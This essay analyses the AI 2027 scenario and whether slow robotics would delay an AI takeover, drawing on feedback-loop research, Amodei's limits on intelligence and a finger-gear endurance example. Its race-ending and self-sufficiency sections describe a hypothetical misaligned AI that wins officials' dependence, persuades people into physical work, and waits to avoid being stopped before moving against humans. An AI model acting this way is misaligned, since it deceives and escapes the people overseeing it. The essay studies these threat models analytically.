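The first part of the scenario does not depend on robots. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separate three feedback loops that could speed up AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms for existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, it helps make more of them. Their companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, calls an explosion that uses only better algorithms a software intelligence explosion. An AI-technology explosion adds better chips, and a full-stack explosion adds larger chip production as well.

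Slow progress in robotics would hardly affect the search for better algorithms. It would delay better chips somewhat if they needed new manufacturing equipment, though existing plants and their human staff could make many new designs. It would slow chip production the most, because increasing production requires building and equipping new plants.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, makes a similar distinction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Some bottlenecks, such as computing power, slow AI progress itself, while others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, slow AI's spread through the economy. If only the second kind causes delays, AI could become superintelligent while most factories still look as they do today.

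In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets more computing power without making any chips. The President uses emergency powers to make rival companies sell OpenBrain most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

How far better algorithms alone could take AI is uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's estimate that one year would most likely bring three years of AI progress, and possibly ten. The scenario's fiftyfold speed-up is much larger, but it may not last. One month at that rate brings about four years of normal progress on algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns. If human researchers would have reached the limits of an approach in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

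### Influence through software and people

In the race ending, Agent-5 gains influence by being useful. It designs popular products, carries out cyberattacks on China for the military, and advises members of Congress and cabinet officials, who come to depend on it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the robot factories come later. If this scenario is right, a delay in robotics would not prevent people from losing control, because the AI can pay or persuade people to do physical work.

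This is also one of the most speculative parts of the story, because it requires an AI that outperforms any group of people at office politics and officials who nearly always take its advice. The reasons to doubt it concern how people and institutions behave, so evidence about robot hands doesn't make it much more or less likely.

Weapons are a partial exception. The AI uses an arms race to get its factories and needs production lines for drones and missiles. But drones don't need dexterous hands, and drone makers can already expand faster than humanoid makers.

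### An economy that can do without people

Slow progress in robotics would delay the point at which AI no longer needs people to repair power lines, replace failed servers and keep chip plants running. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

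A simple calculation shows how long the delay might be. Suppose companies make 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière expect, and count the scenario's robots as humanoids. Output then has to grow 60-fold to reach a million a month. The race ending manages this in a year. At 3.5 to 5.5 times a year, the already optimistic growth that Epoch AI's wartime cases imply, it would take between

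ln 60 / ln 5.5 ≈ 2.4 years and ln 60 / ln 3.5 ≈ 3.3 years.

The zones would reach a million robots a month in 2030 or 2031 instead of at the end of 2028. If everything later in the scenario were delayed by the same amount, the AI would be able to do without people in about 2032.

Those extra years would help only if people used them. The AI in the race ending is in no hurry, because a few years' delay matters very little to it compared with the risk that people would stop it. It could wait for the robots while officials continued to trust it. But people would also have longer to notice that something was wrong while the AI still needed them to keep its computers running.

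In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the writer Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. They discuss the limits of today's humanoid robots, and also tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down, such as a technician's ability to recognize a failing pump by its sound. The scenario's zones would be a good place to collect such knowledge because the AI there watches workers through cameras all day, but it would have to see each rare breakdown at least once or work out the repair itself.

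### Why the physical world might slow everything down

One of the best arguments for a slower physical takeoff comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects very capable AI soon. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asked how much they would achieve when something other than intelligence was scarce, since more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes.

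He lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, including hardware and materials, especially when each experiment depends on the last;
- missing data, which cleverness can't always replace;
- chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead;
- laws, habits and other human constraints;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei concludes that even if AI builds better AI, these other factors will eventually limit its effect on the rest of science. But he expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast, partly because a small number of researchers made the past ones, often years after they had become possible.

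Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts more weight on how slowly people adopt new technology. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which can still transform society. In slides on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing an AI method from developing products and from the spread of those products among users. A better model speeds up the first stage much more than the others. The follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

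Humanoid sales fit this account, since by one count most of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 were not for ordinary manual work. But sales would have looked the same if factories were eager to adopt humanoids that could do the work, and the ones on sale could not yet do much of it.

In the scenario, special economic zones get around slow adoption because governments waive the rules there and the AI builds new factories without waiting for existing companies to change. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the political assumption that fear of losing an arms race would persuade governments to do this. Waiving building permits wouldn't shorten physical tests, though, such as running a gear until it wears out.

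### A finger gear that has to last

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AI systems are designing the new robots in February 2028. By May the factories are running, and the robots match or exceed human dexterity in most types of movement. Suppose the robots' fingers need a new gear that must be tested for 3,000 hours. If the first gears were ready on 1 February and ran day and night, the test would end on 5 June, after the factories had started production.

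Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that AI designers would still need physical experiments, but expect them to need far fewer than human experts do, thanks to excellent simulators and data from robots already in use. In the scenario's AI research, too, speed-ups above about 25 times require an AI much better than people at choosing experiments and learning from them. Recent robotics results support the idea. SimEX learned new skills from five real trials per task, and RoboBuilder's researchers built about 1.4 robots for each one that worked. However, those trials were short, and the gear needs a long trial.

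An AI could avoid the long test by asking less of the gear. If workers could swap a robot's fingers as easily as a drill bit, the fingers might need to last only 300 hours. Testing them would take 12.5 days, and the zones could fit in seven rounds of tests between February and May. But a robot working day and night would use up

8,760 / 300 ≈ 29 sets of fingers a year,

compared with about three sets that last 3,000 hours. A million robots would need 29 million sets a year, and precision gears are already scarce.

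The sensible plan would be to start with the short-lived fingers and switch to better ones after they passed the long test. The endurance test would then delay the durable gear by four months, but not the first robots. Amodei's limit still applies to the gear, but the AI gets around it for the robot as a whole by making many more parts. How well this works depends on whether the gear factories can make enough gears. It would also work better in a zone full of AI-directed workers than in a home, where few owners would want to change a robot's fingers every two weeks.

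### The scenario's record so far

In July 2026, Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario had predicted the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026. He was judging his own work, and the prediction concerns the part of the scenario that involves the least physical work.

According to Astral Codex Ten, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing AI 2027. The team kept 2027 in the scenario because he still thought it was the single most likely year. If the intelligence explosion comes later, robot makers will have more time to prepare, so the gap between superintelligence and a robot economy could be shorter than in the scenario.

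The scenario's robot designers also rely on data from large robot fleets that Tesla and other companies have built by 2027. At the end of 2026, these fleets looked behind schedule but still possible. Tesla had only just started production, but if it built the robots it wants for its Optimus Academy in 2027, it would have a large fleet.

The fivefold faster factory conversion remains a guess, but a company could test a small version of it with current AI systems. The AI systems would plan the refit of one production line, direct the workers and follow up with suppliers. The company would then compare the time taken with that of a similar refit that people managed. The most useful measurement would be how long workers waited for machines to arrive or pass their tests, because a more capable AI might not shorten those waits.
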